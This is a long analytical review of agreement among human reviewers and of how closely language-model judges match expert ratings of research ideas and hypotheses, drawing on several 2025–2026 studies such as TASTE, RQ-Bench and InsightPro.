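*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* measures agreement between conference reviewers, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences between 2017 and 2025. The researchers took pairs of papers from the same conference and checked whether the scores from one reviewer slot (say, Reviewer 1 of each paper) favoured the same paper as the scores from another slot. The two slots favoured the same paper in 61.0% of comparisons.

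Solving the conversion formula for $r$ gives $\sin(0.11\pi) \approx 0.34$. If reviewers are interchangeable and their errors are independent, this correlation between two reviewers is also the reliability of a single reviewer's scores. A perfect judge, whose scores exactly matched what reviewers' opinions have in common, would correlate with a single reviewer at $\sqrt{0.34} \approx 0.58$. It would pick the same paper as that reviewer in only about 70% of pairs.

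The table extends the calculation to averages of several reviewers. The last column is for a judge exactly as good as one reviewer.

| Reviewers averaged | Reliability of the average | Accuracy of a perfect judge | Accuracy of a judge as good as one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 70% | 61% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 78% | 65% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 87% | 68% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 100% | 70% |

An automatic judge can therefore exceed the 61% agreement that reviewers reach with each other. A judge with 61% accuracy against single reviewers is as good as one reviewer, and a judge with 66% would be better. The same judge can also score anywhere from 61% to 70% depending on how many reviewers contribute to each label, so accuracies from studies with different numbers of raters are not comparable.

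These figures depend on several assumptions. Real conference scores come in whole steps, so papers can tie, and leaving out ties would remove the closest comparisons and raise agreement. The two papers in a pair usually have different reviewers, so some of the disagreement comes from differences in how strictly people score and would disappear if one person read both. Reviewers may also share errors, such as a preference for famous laboratories. Shared errors raise agreement, and the "perfect" judge in the table would reproduce them.

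The estimate of reliability also matters a lot. With the reliability of 0.14 that Lu and colleagues found, two reviewers would agree on about 54% of pairs, and a perfect judge would match either one on 62%. Correcting an observed correlation for attenuation is risky because the result depends on the same estimate. If a perfectly consistent judge correlates with single reviewers at 0.3, the corrected correlation is 0.51 when human reliability is 0.34, but 0.80 when it is 0.14.

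### Reviewers who judge plans

Grant review is closer to rating research ideas than conference review is, because grant reviewers have to judge a plan, while conference reviewers can look at results. For *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and kept 89,284 for their main analysis. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than between reviewers of the same application.

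The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders. By the conversion formula, two reviewers would rank a random pair of applications in the same order about 56% to 59% of the time. Averaging the three to five reviews a typical application received raised the reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

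Adjusting every score for how harsh or generous its reviewer generally was reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications.

Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed more than panel members, by about 15% of the average disagreement, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Specialists may notice more things worth arguing about, or funders may send them the hardest applications. Either way, we can't assume that specialists would agree more about research ideas than the general STEM graduates who rated AutoDiscovery's hypotheses. More thorough reviewing was associated with slightly less disagreement (about 6%).

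Showing raters examples seems an easier way to align them, but it can change the quality they rate without making them more accurate. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) asked 72 people with science or engineering degrees to rate the originality of students' solutions to design problems. Their ratings correlated with those of an expert panel at 0.47 if they had first seen three solutions with their scores and at 0.44 if they had not, which is not a significant difference. However, the originality ratings of people who saw the examples were less closely tied to how remote a solution was from everyday ideas.

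Reviewers can agree closely and still give unreliable scores. The funder whose reviewers disagreed least, the Foundation Dam, also had the lowest reliability, at 0.18. Its scores covered the narrowest range, so even small disagreements were large compared with the differences between applications. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement among reviewers of a European grant scheme and suggest that the generally high quality of the proposals may partly explain it. Reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high score will agree with one another, but their scores won't show which proposal is best. The same could easily happen when a panel rates one system's most promising ideas.

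### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to turn noisy opinions about research ideas into a usable test for model judges. They studied proposals for empirical AI safety research and measured overall merit, not interestingness or utility. They filled in many of the details that a bare rating scale leaves open by asking raters to imagine they were mentors choosing projects for two research fellows with four months and a computing budget of $15,000 a month.

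The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 human-written proposals and had it work out questions that could have motivated them. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. After several rounds of automatic filtering with some human review, three proposals remained for each of 45 questions, 135 in all. This filtering probably made the raters' task harder, because it removed much of the variation in quality. The raters gave 1,071 overall scores on a scale from 1 to 5, and 72% of them were a 2 or a 3.

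Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. For each question, four of them first worked alone, scoring the proposals and stating their confidence. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

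| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The researchers highlight the rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, which combines discussion with a filter for strong confidence. Without the filter, discussion did not raise agreement. Among confident raters, agreement rose from 59% to 68% with discussion, but each figure rests on only 60 to 80 comparisons, so the difference could be chance. Averaging the two partners' earlier scores gave 57%, which is weak evidence that talking added something.

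Hesselberg and colleagues warn that discussion may lead panel members to converge because of authority or group pressure, without judging any better. This common objection has less force in TASTE because the two pairs had not spoken to each other about those proposals, so conformity within a pair could not by itself produce agreement with the other pair.

An unfiltered comparison can establish little when raters agree only 53% of the time. That rate implies a correlation of about 0.09 between two raters, so a judge who knew their shared opinion perfectly would match one rater in only about 60% of pairs. In a separate exercise without discussion or confidence ratings, proposals from the AI system won about half of their comparisons with human-written ones. This is weak evidence that the two were equally good, because the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time, and raters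 who choose at random will produce a tie between any two systems. Baig and colleagues therefore treat the result as mostly noise.

#### What the filter removes

For the final benchmark, the researchers kept pairs in which one rater was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That rater's preference became the gold label, meaning the answer treated as correct. They also allowed pairs from different questions and limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 candidate pairs. This left 92 pairs built from 50 proposals.

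On the 85 pairs where other researchers scored one proposal above the other, their scores agreed with the gold labels 77% of the time. The arcsine formula doesn't apply to this number, because the filter removed the close calls that a bell curve would contain. The estimate also depends on which pairs were kept after limiting how often each proposal could appear. Other random selections gave 70% to 82%, and agreement was about 70% on the 52 pairs without the four most frequent proposals.

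The filter removed some researchers' opinions along with the noise. Only six of the ten researchers supplied any gold labels, and two of them supplied 65 of the 92. Someone who is often unsure, or who rarely uses the ends of the scale, contributes few labels. Unfamiliar proposals may also drop out more often, because people have less reason to feel confident about them, and those may be the proposals for which a research system most needs advice.

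A clear failure on the remaining pairs would still be informative, because a judge that can't tell an idea one researcher confidently rated 4 from one the same researcher confidently rated 2 is unlikely to do better on close calls. Success would be less informative, because a system choosing among its own best ideas mostly has to make the kind of close comparisons that the filter removed.

#### How the models did

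Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, the newest from July 2026. Claude Fable 5 came first with 60% and Gemini 3.1 Pro last with 41%. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses would score between about 40% and 60% nearly every time, and the best of 19 independent guessers would typically score about 60%. Luck does not fully explain the results, though, because Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it scored 62% on the 52 pairs without the most frequent proposals. The human figure on those 52 pairs is about 70%, and the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

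Swapping the order of the two proposals strongly affected some models, changing their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points on average. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even though the researchers averaged over both orders.

The models also gave too much weight to the question behind a proposal. Raters were told to judge the proposal itself, not how well it answered the question, but when both proposals in a pair came from the same question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on fit with that question, compared with 5% for other pairs. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the pairs from different questions but only 31% of those from the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on average, though only 18 pairs shared a question.

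In another test, five models judged which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel. Their judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the researchers' labels (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated better with the labels (0.36 to 0.51) and almost not at all with their own preferences. The models could apparently detect something the researchers valued but gave it little weight in their overall preferences. Seeing the researchers' earlier ratings helped some models, raising Kimi K3 from 59% to 66%, and hurt others. Models given these ratings often explained their choices with crude rules about which techniques a given rater liked.

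### The same person a few weeks later

Agreement between experts does not show whether each of them would give the same answer again. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested this with scientists from six departments at Duke University. Each scientist rated seven ideas in each of two surveys, usually a few weeks apart. Six of the ideas came from a language model and changed between surveys. The seventh came from a published paper close to the scientist's field and was the same both times, but no scientist knew it would return. The scientists rated overall quality from 0 to 10 and eight narrower qualities, including originality, on shorter scales. "Interesting" is the second-lowest of the four levels on the originality scale.

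The first version of the paper covered 57 scientists and 7,182 ratings, after the researchers excluded three people as extremely inconsistent. The repeated idea's rating for overall quality rose by 0.61 points, which was statistically significant (P = 0.005). The revised version covers 63 scientists and 7,938 ratings and excludes nobody. The rise is now 0.44 points and no longer significant (P = 0.121). Across eight ways of handling outliers, the rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points, with P values from 0.036 to 0.226. The evidence that scientists became more generous is therefore weak.

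There is better evidence that individual scientists are inconsistent. When they rated the same idea twice, their ratings had a reliability of 0.586. Judging from the published figures, the difference between a scientist's two ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points on the ten-point scale. The importance scientists attached to the narrower qualities did not change significantly.

Between the surveys, the researchers also adjusted a model judge to fit the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas from the same pool. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the unchanged idea's score also rose, by 0.44 points. After the researchers subtracted each scientist's change on that idea, the difference between the new and old ideas was −0.16 points (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45).

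This interval is also compatible with a real gain of 0.29, so adjusting the judge may have worked, but the raw gain does not prove that it did. The correction is noisy because it relies on one repeated idea per person, and it assumes that ratings of all ideas drift together. A separate group of 24 people who rated all seven of their ideas twice raised their scores by only 0.13 points on average, which was not significant. Repeating several ideas for everyone would make the correction far more precise.

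### Noise and taste

Inconsistency and difference of opinion both lower agreement, but they call for different treatment. Suppose that person $i$ rates idea $j$ on occasion $t$:

$$y_{ijt} = q_j + b_i + d_{ij} + e_{ijt}.$$

Here $q_j$ is the part of the opinion that everyone shares, $b_i$ is the person's general generosity, $d_{ij}$ is that person's lasting reaction to this particular idea, and $e_{ijt}$ is the part that would change on another day. Hesselberg and colleagues call the last three level, pattern and occasion noise. Averaging over many people keeps $q_j$ and shrinks the other three terms. It is right to shrink $e_{ijt}$, because it doesn't reflect a lasting opinion, but $d_{ij}$ may be a considered opinion, such as a theorist's lack of interest in a question that engineers care about.

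An idea that three people rate 9 and three rate 3 has the same average as one that all six rate 6. A laboratory that wants a project someone will pursue with conviction should probably prefer the first idea, but the average doesn't distinguish the two.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that, after adjusting for how generously each person rates, shared opinion accounts for 30% of the variation in ratings, lasting personal reactions for another 30%, and passing noise for 40%. A judge that perfectly predicts the average opinion would match one person's choice between two ideas 68% of the time. A judge that also knows that person's lasting reactions could reach 78%. Someone who measured only the agreement between raters would mistake those ten points for noise that no judge could predict.

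Separating disagreement between experts from each expert's own inconsistency requires the same people to rate the same ideas more than once, which few studies arrange. A language model sorted 129 disagreements from the discussions in TASTE by their main cause. In 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found the text confusing. Careful reading or better writing could remove those disagreements. In 9% one researcher didn't know about earlier work. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, and experiments could eventually settle some of those. Another 21% arose because the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which more careful rating would not change.

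### When more than one rating is defensible

A single person may also find several answers reasonable. Someone who has to say whether a hypothesis is interesting might think "yes, for a theorist" and "no, for an engineer", and then has to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate. They distinguish a forced choice, in which the rater gives one answer, from a response set, in which the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. Their model of the forced choices is

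$$O = F\,E\,\theta^{*}.$$

The list $\theta^{*}$ gives the share of raters who would endorse each response set after careful thought, $E$ describes how lapses of attention distort those sets, and $F$ describes how raters choose when they must give a single answer.

Suppose that 30% of raters find only "yes" reasonable, 20% only "no", and 50% both. Nobody makes mistakes, but people who accept both answers pick "no" four times out of five, perhaps out of caution. Then

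$$\begin{pmatrix} O_{\text{yes}} \\ O_{\text{no}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ 0.2 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In this example, 40% of raters choose "yes" and 60% choose "no" when they must pick one, so the majority label is "no". A judge that answers "yes" is marked wrong, although 80% of raters consider "yes" reasonable and only 70% consider "no" reasonable. The forced choices can't reveal this, because the same split would arise if 40% of raters accepted only "yes" and 60% accepted only "no". Over many items, the usual validation against majority labels will favour judges that happen to choose between two acceptable answers the way people do.

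Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences by using five commercial language models to judge the toxicity of comments. The judge they selected with the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected by taking indeterminacy into account. The size of the effect may not carry over to interestingness. But the problem is unlikely to be smaller there, because asking only whether an idea is interesting leaves at least as much unstated as asking whether a comment is toxic.

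Raters of research ideas could mark every score they would defend, and a judge's score would count as correct if it fell within that range. But wide ranges would make this test too easy. If most raters accept anything from 5 to 7, a judge that always answers 6 will pass regardless of the idea. The test therefore also needs to check whether the judge correctly orders pairs of ideas whose ranges don't overlap, such as 2 to 4 and 7 to 9.

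## How closely model judges follow experts

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues) compares model judges with several thousand working scientists and concludes that no automatic judge it tested can yet replace an expert. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) each report a model that agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. The studies used different judges, raters and ideas, and reported agreement on different scales, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

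### Scientists rating hypotheses about their own papers

Bao and colleagues started with 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, mostly in biology and medicine. For each one, a language model extracted the research question, the background and the authors' own hypotheses. The researchers gave the question and background to 26 models, which proposed new hypotheses, and invited 112,101 authors to rate five of the models' hypotheses about their own paper. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

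The scientists rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it in a future paper. They first had to pass a test on the definitions. Novelty meant how much the hypothesis added to the question and background, and feasibility meant how far someone could design a concrete experiment to test it.

Few raters could know the subject better than these scientists. But only one person rated each hypothesis, so the survey can't be used to measure how well two experts would have agreed. The scientists also knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have changed their ratings. This should have less effect on comparisons between two hypotheses rated by the same person, because that person knew both came from AI.

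Three models rated the same hypotheses with the same instructions: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. None of their ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. o4-mini Deep Research did best, and all three models came closest to the scientists when rating probability.

How bad a correlation of 0.35 is depends on how reliable the scientists' ratings were. If one scientist is as reliable as one conference reviewer, even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.58. The correlations also pool ratings from all the scientists, so a judge's correlation is lower if its scores don't account for some scientists being more generous than others.

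#### Scores that bunch together

The model judges put nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists rated weak ones harshly. When the researchers encouraged the use of extreme scores, the standard deviation of the judges' ratings grew by only 0.33 points.

When a judge's ratings bunch together, rounding can lower their correlation with expert ratings, because a judge that uses only 6 and 7 gives the same score to many hypotheses that it might have been able to tell apart. Without rounding, the correlation would stay the same if every rating moved proportionally closer to the average.

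A test on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses shows the effect. Both hypotheses in a pair came from the same scientist, who had rated one above the other. The judges either rated the two separately or compared them directly to pick the better one.

| Judge | Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | Separate ratings | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Direct comparison | 61% | 59% | 61% |
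| DeepSeek R1 | Separate ratings | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Direct comparison | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Separate ratings | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct comparison | 53% | 58% | 60% |

Most of the separate ratings match the scientist's preference less often than a coin toss would, because a tie counts as a mistake. If Gemini tied on 40% of the novelty pairs and guessed on the rest, it would score 30%. These results therefore depend as much on how often a model gives two ideas the same score as on how well it judges them. The direct comparisons rule out ties, and the best of them match the scientist's preference 61% of the time, which is roughly what a correlation of 0.35 implies.

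Simpler measures of novelty did no better than chance on the same pairs. One was the perplexity of a text given the background, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. The researchers averaged perplexity over four small models. The four models' values agreed closely, but their average had almost no correlation with the scientists' ratings of novelty.

#### A preference for hypotheses from models

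DeepSeek R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the authors' hypotheses 6.20. Gemini's averages were 6.67 and 4.36. A language model had extracted and summarised the authors' hypotheses, so a preference for machine-written prose is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

It is less clear that the preference is a mistake. The scientists rated only the models' hypotheses, so the survey can't show whether they would have agreed with the judges' comparison. Authors also tend to write an introduction that leads up to their hypothesis, so their hypothesis may actually add less to that background than someone else's would.

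### What scientists would pursue

Willingness to pursue is the survey's nearest measure of utility. It fills in some of the details that the word "useful" leaves open, since it asks about one person and one purpose, a future paper. To find out what goes with it, the researchers separated each scientist's average ratings from the ups and downs around that average. In simplified form, their model of the ups and downs is

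$$\Delta w \approx 0.31\,\Delta p + 0.13\,\Delta f + 0.12\,\Delta n + 1.28\,\Delta s,$$

where $w$ is willingness, $p$ probability, $f$ feasibility, $n$ novelty, and $s$ the similarity in meaning between the hypothesis and the scientist's own, with 1 as the maximum. A hypothesis that a scientist rated two points more probable than usual gained about 0.6 points of willingness. Two extra points of novelty added only about 0.24.

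Bao and colleagues describe similarity as the strongest single correlate of willingness, but its coefficient is the largest partly because similarity covers a much shorter range than the nine-point ratings. A rise of 0.1 in similarity directly adds 0.13 points to willingness. More similar ideas also tend to be rated higher for probability and feasibility and lower for novelty, which brings the total to roughly 0.23 points. Scientists seem to favour ideas like their own, but the effect is moderate.

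Highly cited scientists were slightly less willing to pursue the hypotheses, although they rated the hypotheses' quality no lower. Willingness was on average 0.16 points lower at the top of a field's citation ranking than at the bottom. Most of this difference came from social science, where it was about 0.5 points, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 in the other fields.

Together, these factors, including field and each scientist's average ratings, account for about 40% of the variation in willingness. So a judge that exactly reproduced a scientist's ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability would still miss most of what decides whether that scientist would take up the idea. Some of the rest is noise, and some reflects the money, equipment and time a scientist has. The pairwise tests cover only those three qualities, so they don't show how well a judge could predict willingness.

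### A judge trained on the ratings

The researchers also trained a reward model, starting from Qwen3-14B, a medium-sized open model. They used the Bradley–Terry loss with one addition, so that strong preferences count for more:

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta-\lambda m)}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the model's gap in favour of the preferred hypothesis, $m$ is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $m$. With $\lambda = 1$, ratings of 8 and 3 push the model to separate the hypotheses by more than 5 units, while ratings of 6 and 5 require only a little more than 1.

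The version trained on biology chose the hypothesis that the scientist had rated more novel in 69% of unseen pairs. It scored 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. The social-science version scored 64% on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. Three leading general-purpose reward models scored between 47% and 51% on novelty, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so training on ordinary human preferences does not teach a model to judge the novelty of research.

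The researchers point out that their reward model exceeds the 61% agreement rate among conference reviewers. However, that rate comes from different people reviewing finished papers. The reward model had the easier task of predicting which of two hypotheses one scientist would choose, with that scientist's own ideas in the prompt.

The reward model's lead over ordinary judges also depends on the comparison. A single reward model for all fields reached 62% to 63% on novelty, hardly better than the 61% that o4-mini Deep Research achieved by direct comparison. The 69% in biology is a clearer gain and suggests that researchers in a field share distinct tastes that a model can learn from enough examples.

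The reward model also provides some evidence of discriminant validity. Versions trained only on novelty scored 41% to 49% on feasibility, so they had learned something other than general quality. The separation is incomplete, because a version trained only on probability still picked the more novel hypothesis in 62% of biology pairs.

### Opposite verdicts on research questions

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compares human and model ideas, which the survey does not. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions from 746 computer-science papers. A language model reconstructed each question from the paper's contributions and the gaps it addresses in earlier work. Six models then read the background papers and wrote five questions of their own for each case.

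Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap. When Gemini scored the questions one at a time, GPT-5.5's best question beat the paper's question on non-obviousness in 44.5% of cases and tied in 48.4%. When Gemini saw all the questions together, GPT-5.5's best question won in 79.3% of cases.

Some of that lead comes from giving GPT-5.5 five attempts. A judge that scored six questions at random, without ties, would rank one of the model's five first 83% of the time. The extra attempts don't explain the whole lead, because the weakest model's best question won only 39.5% of its comparisons under the same procedure.

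Two experts then compared the paper's question with GPT-5.5's best one in 50 cases, without knowing which was which. They considered only non-obviousness.

| Rater | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts favoured the papers' questions even though GPT-5.5 had five attempts, whereas both model judges favoured GPT-5.5. This makes it more likely that the judges' preference in the survey was also at least partly an error. However, Sinhahajari and colleagues only used papers that were in the most-cited tenth of their subfields and had been published in a journal or conference, so the experts were comparing GPT-5.5 with successful human questions.

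#### Whether specific detail misleads the judges

The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow, like small changes to a background paper. When asked which question depended less on a single source, both model judges chose the paper's question more than 80% of the time. The judges could apparently detect narrowness but did not count it against a question's novelty.

In a second test, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote questions from a less restrictive prompt. The questions became broader, and the Gemini judge's average score for their originality fell from 2.39 to 1.90. The judge had apparently been scoring specific detail as originality. The experts still preferred the papers' questions, in 62% and 56% of 50 new cases.

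#### How much agreement chance would produce

An expert and a judge gave the same verdict in only 22% to 40% of the first 50 cases, compared with 60% for the two experts. These percentages need a baseline, because raters with opposite preferences will seldom agree. If Expert 1 and Gemini had decided independently, each with the preferences in the table, they would have agreed with probability

$$0.14\times0.82 + 0.78\times0.08 + 0.08\times0.10 \approx 0.19.$$

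The same calculation for every pair of raters gives these baselines:

| Raters | First test: actual / by chance | Second test: actual / by chance |
|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 60% / 49% | 54% / 44% |
| The two judges | 52% / 47% | 62% / 35% |
| Expert 1 and Gemini | 22% / 19% | 30% / 30% |
| Expert 1 and DeepSeek | 28% / 24% | 40% / 36% |
| Expert 2 and Gemini | 40% / 36% | 34% / 33% |
| Expert 2 and DeepSeek | 34% / 32% | 38% / 37% |

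Every expert-judge pair is within four points of chance. The judges therefore disagreed with the experts about the general level of the models' questions and could barely predict which cases the experts would decide differently. The experts beat chance by about ten points in each test, a modest margin for samples of 50.

The same check weakens another of the paper's conclusions. Sinhahajari and colleagues report a strong link between the judges' verdicts on narrowness and the experts' verdicts on non-obviousness. They base this on the judges matching Expert 1 in 72% and 76% of cases, but chance alone would give 66% and 71%, because the judges and experts all usually chose the paper's question. The judges matched Expert 2 slightly less often than they would have by chance.

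### Two studies in which judges did well

InsightPro is a database that condenses 256,227 AI papers into short findings and open problems, which a model reads before it proposes ideas. Liu and colleagues used model judges to compare it with other systems, so they checked the judges against three experts. The sample had 72 ideas, one from each of six systems in each of 12 subject areas. All six systems used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to generate them. The experts and the model judges scored each idea on contribution, importance, conceptual novelty, novelty relative to the literature, soundness and proposal quality.

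Averaged over the six qualities, the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and those of Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest of five model judges, at 0.43. Astra agreed with the experts as closely as they agreed with one another on every quality except soundness, which was the hardest for everyone to agree on.

With 72 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.59 on one quality means the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.72. How Astra compares with an expert also depends on whether 0.59 is its correlation with individual experts or with their average. If it is with the average of all three, Astra should be compared with a fourth expert, whose correlation with that average would be about 0.67, so Astra would be a little worse than an expert.

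Artiles and colleagues built a system that combines concepts that fit together but that no existing group of researchers is likely to combine. They checked their judge, GPT-5.5, on reports from an automated pipeline that had developed the ideas, run small experiments and written up the results. They recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and a background in computing, and each person compared one of ten pairs of reports, with five people per pair.

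GPT-5.5, the judge, agreed with individual experts in 68% of comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other in 58%. The uncertainty range around 68% is 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. The judge also matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs. Random guessing would match at least eight about one time in eighteen. With five experts per pair and 58% agreement between them, a judge that always sided with the majority would match individual experts in 72% to 78% of comparisons. GPT-5.5 came fairly close to that limit.

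This check covers reports that contain experimental results, but the researchers also used GPT-5.5 to judge a tournament between short descriptions of ideas. Ideas based on Gemini's choice of concepts won 54% of their matches, and those based on Claude's choice won 49%. Ten people who rated a smaller sample preferred the ideas based on Claude's choices, giving them an average of 4.03 out of 5, against 3.68 for Gemini's. The two results may be compatible, because the judge was selecting for plausible ideas that researchers were unlikely to propose, and the human sample was small. Still, they show why a check on reports can't simply be applied to ideas.

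The same ten people rated how worthwhile each idea would be for a researcher or laboratory to pursue, which is close to utility. Claude's ideas averaged 4.40. Ideas built from randomly chosen concepts averaged 4.00, above the 3.80 for Gemini's. As with AutoDiscovery's questionnaire, people may find it easy to call almost any reasonable proposal worthwhile.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less when their results are put on a common scale. If scores follow a bell curve, Astra's correlation of 0.59 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 70%, and the 0.57 between experts corresponds to 69%. GPT-5.5's accuracy is 68%. The best prompted judge in the survey reached 61%, which is still seven to nine points lower. RQ-Bench's results differ from those of all three studies.

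Differences in judge strength explain some of the gap. The five judges in the InsightPro check scored the same 72 ideas, and their correlations rose with model strength from 0.43 to 0.59, which corresponds to a rise in pairwise accuracy from about 64% to 70%. The survey's judges date from 2025, but RQ-Bench used two strong models from 2026 and still found almost no agreement with experts beyond chance. The best of 19 models on TASTE's proposals reached only 60%.

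The range of ideas probably matters as much. The scientists in the survey compared hypotheses that all addressed the same question from their own paper. The InsightPro sample mixed 12 subjects and six systems, and the researchers did not rewrite the ideas in a common format. If differences between subjects and systems accounted for 35% of the variation in experts' scores, a judge that scored ideas only by subject and system would reach 0.59, even if it could not choose between two ideas from the same system and subject. Correlations calculated within each system and subject would show how much of the 0.59 remains.

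The experts also differed in what they knew. Authors know about their own unpublished results and the approaches that have failed in their laboratory, which no model can read about. Three experts who cover 12 areas of AI, or people recruited online, have to rely more on the text, as the judge does. Agreement with such raters is easier to achieve and is weaker evidence that a judge can predict what specialists would want.

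Finally, the studies measured different qualities. RQ-Bench tested non-obviousness, which is hard to judge without knowing what would have occurred to other researchers. InsightPro's figure averages six qualities, including the proposal's general quality. Importance is the closest of the six to utility. None of the studies asked experts to rate interestingness on its own.

### Wording, detail and output probabilities

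A valid judge should give the same verdict when only the wording changes. In the survey, direct comparisons changed markedly when the researchers swapped the two hypotheses or asked which was worse instead of better. The models tested on TASTE were also sensitive to order.

The amount of detail has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues had a model expand short idea summaries into full research plans without changing the core idea. Averaged over two judges, their main system's soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, and its score for novelty relative to the literature rose by about 2.7 points out of 100. Its importance score fell slightly. The longer versions also drew on further reading, so they differed in more than length.

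Liu and colleagues also cite two benchmarks on these weaknesses. SoundnessBench concerns models' tendency to be too optimistic when they judge a proposal's methods before anyone has carried it out. SciStyleBench measures how much scores change when the presentation changes but the scientific content stays the same.

A judge's output probabilities might help with bunched scores. A model that answers "7" also gives some probability to 6 and 8, and a program can use the average

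$$\bar r = \sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of rating $k$. Suppose a judge gives one hypothesis a 7 with 80% probability and a 6 with 20%, and gives another a 7 with 60% and an 8 with 40%. Its most likely rating is 7 for both, but the averages are 6.8 and 7.4.

The survey suggests that ties hide usable information. On probability, DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose from 48% with separate ratings to 60% when it had to choose. If the judge tied on 20% of the pairs, it must have chosen correctly on about 60% of those, the same rate as on the rest. Averaged ratings might recover the same information without the instability of direct comparisons, though this is untested here. They would not correct a model that mistakes narrow detail for originality, because its probabilities would reflect the same mistake. Perplexity also comes from output probabilities, and its failure shows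 that such numbers are not automatically closer to expert opinion.

### Errors that judges and generators share

A judge can agree with experts as well as another expert does and still make errors that no expert would make. Suppose its score for an idea is

$$J = q + b\,m + e,$$

where $q$ is the experts' shared opinion, $m$ is 1 if a model conceived the idea and 0 if a person did, $b$ is a bonus for ideas from models, and $e$ is random error. In a test where every idea comes from a model, $m$ is always 1. The bonus then adds the same amount to every score, and neither the correlation nor the pairwise accuracy changes, whether $b$ is 0 or 3.

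The InsightPro check was a test of this kind, further complicated because GPT-6 Astra judged ideas it had generated itself. The reports that GPT-5.5 judged also all came from models. Both studies can support using a judge to compare one model's ideas with another's, but they can't show whether judges prefer models' ideas in general to human ones. The survey and RQ-Bench included human ideas, and that preference appeared in both.

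Judges can also share errors about particular ideas. In the second RQ-Bench test, the two judges, Gemini and DeepSeek, gave the same verdict in 62% of cases, compared with 35% expected by chance, yet neither agreed with either expert much more often than chance. The judges come from different companies but evidently had something in common that the experts did not share. A researcher who used one judge to validate the other would have found good agreement.

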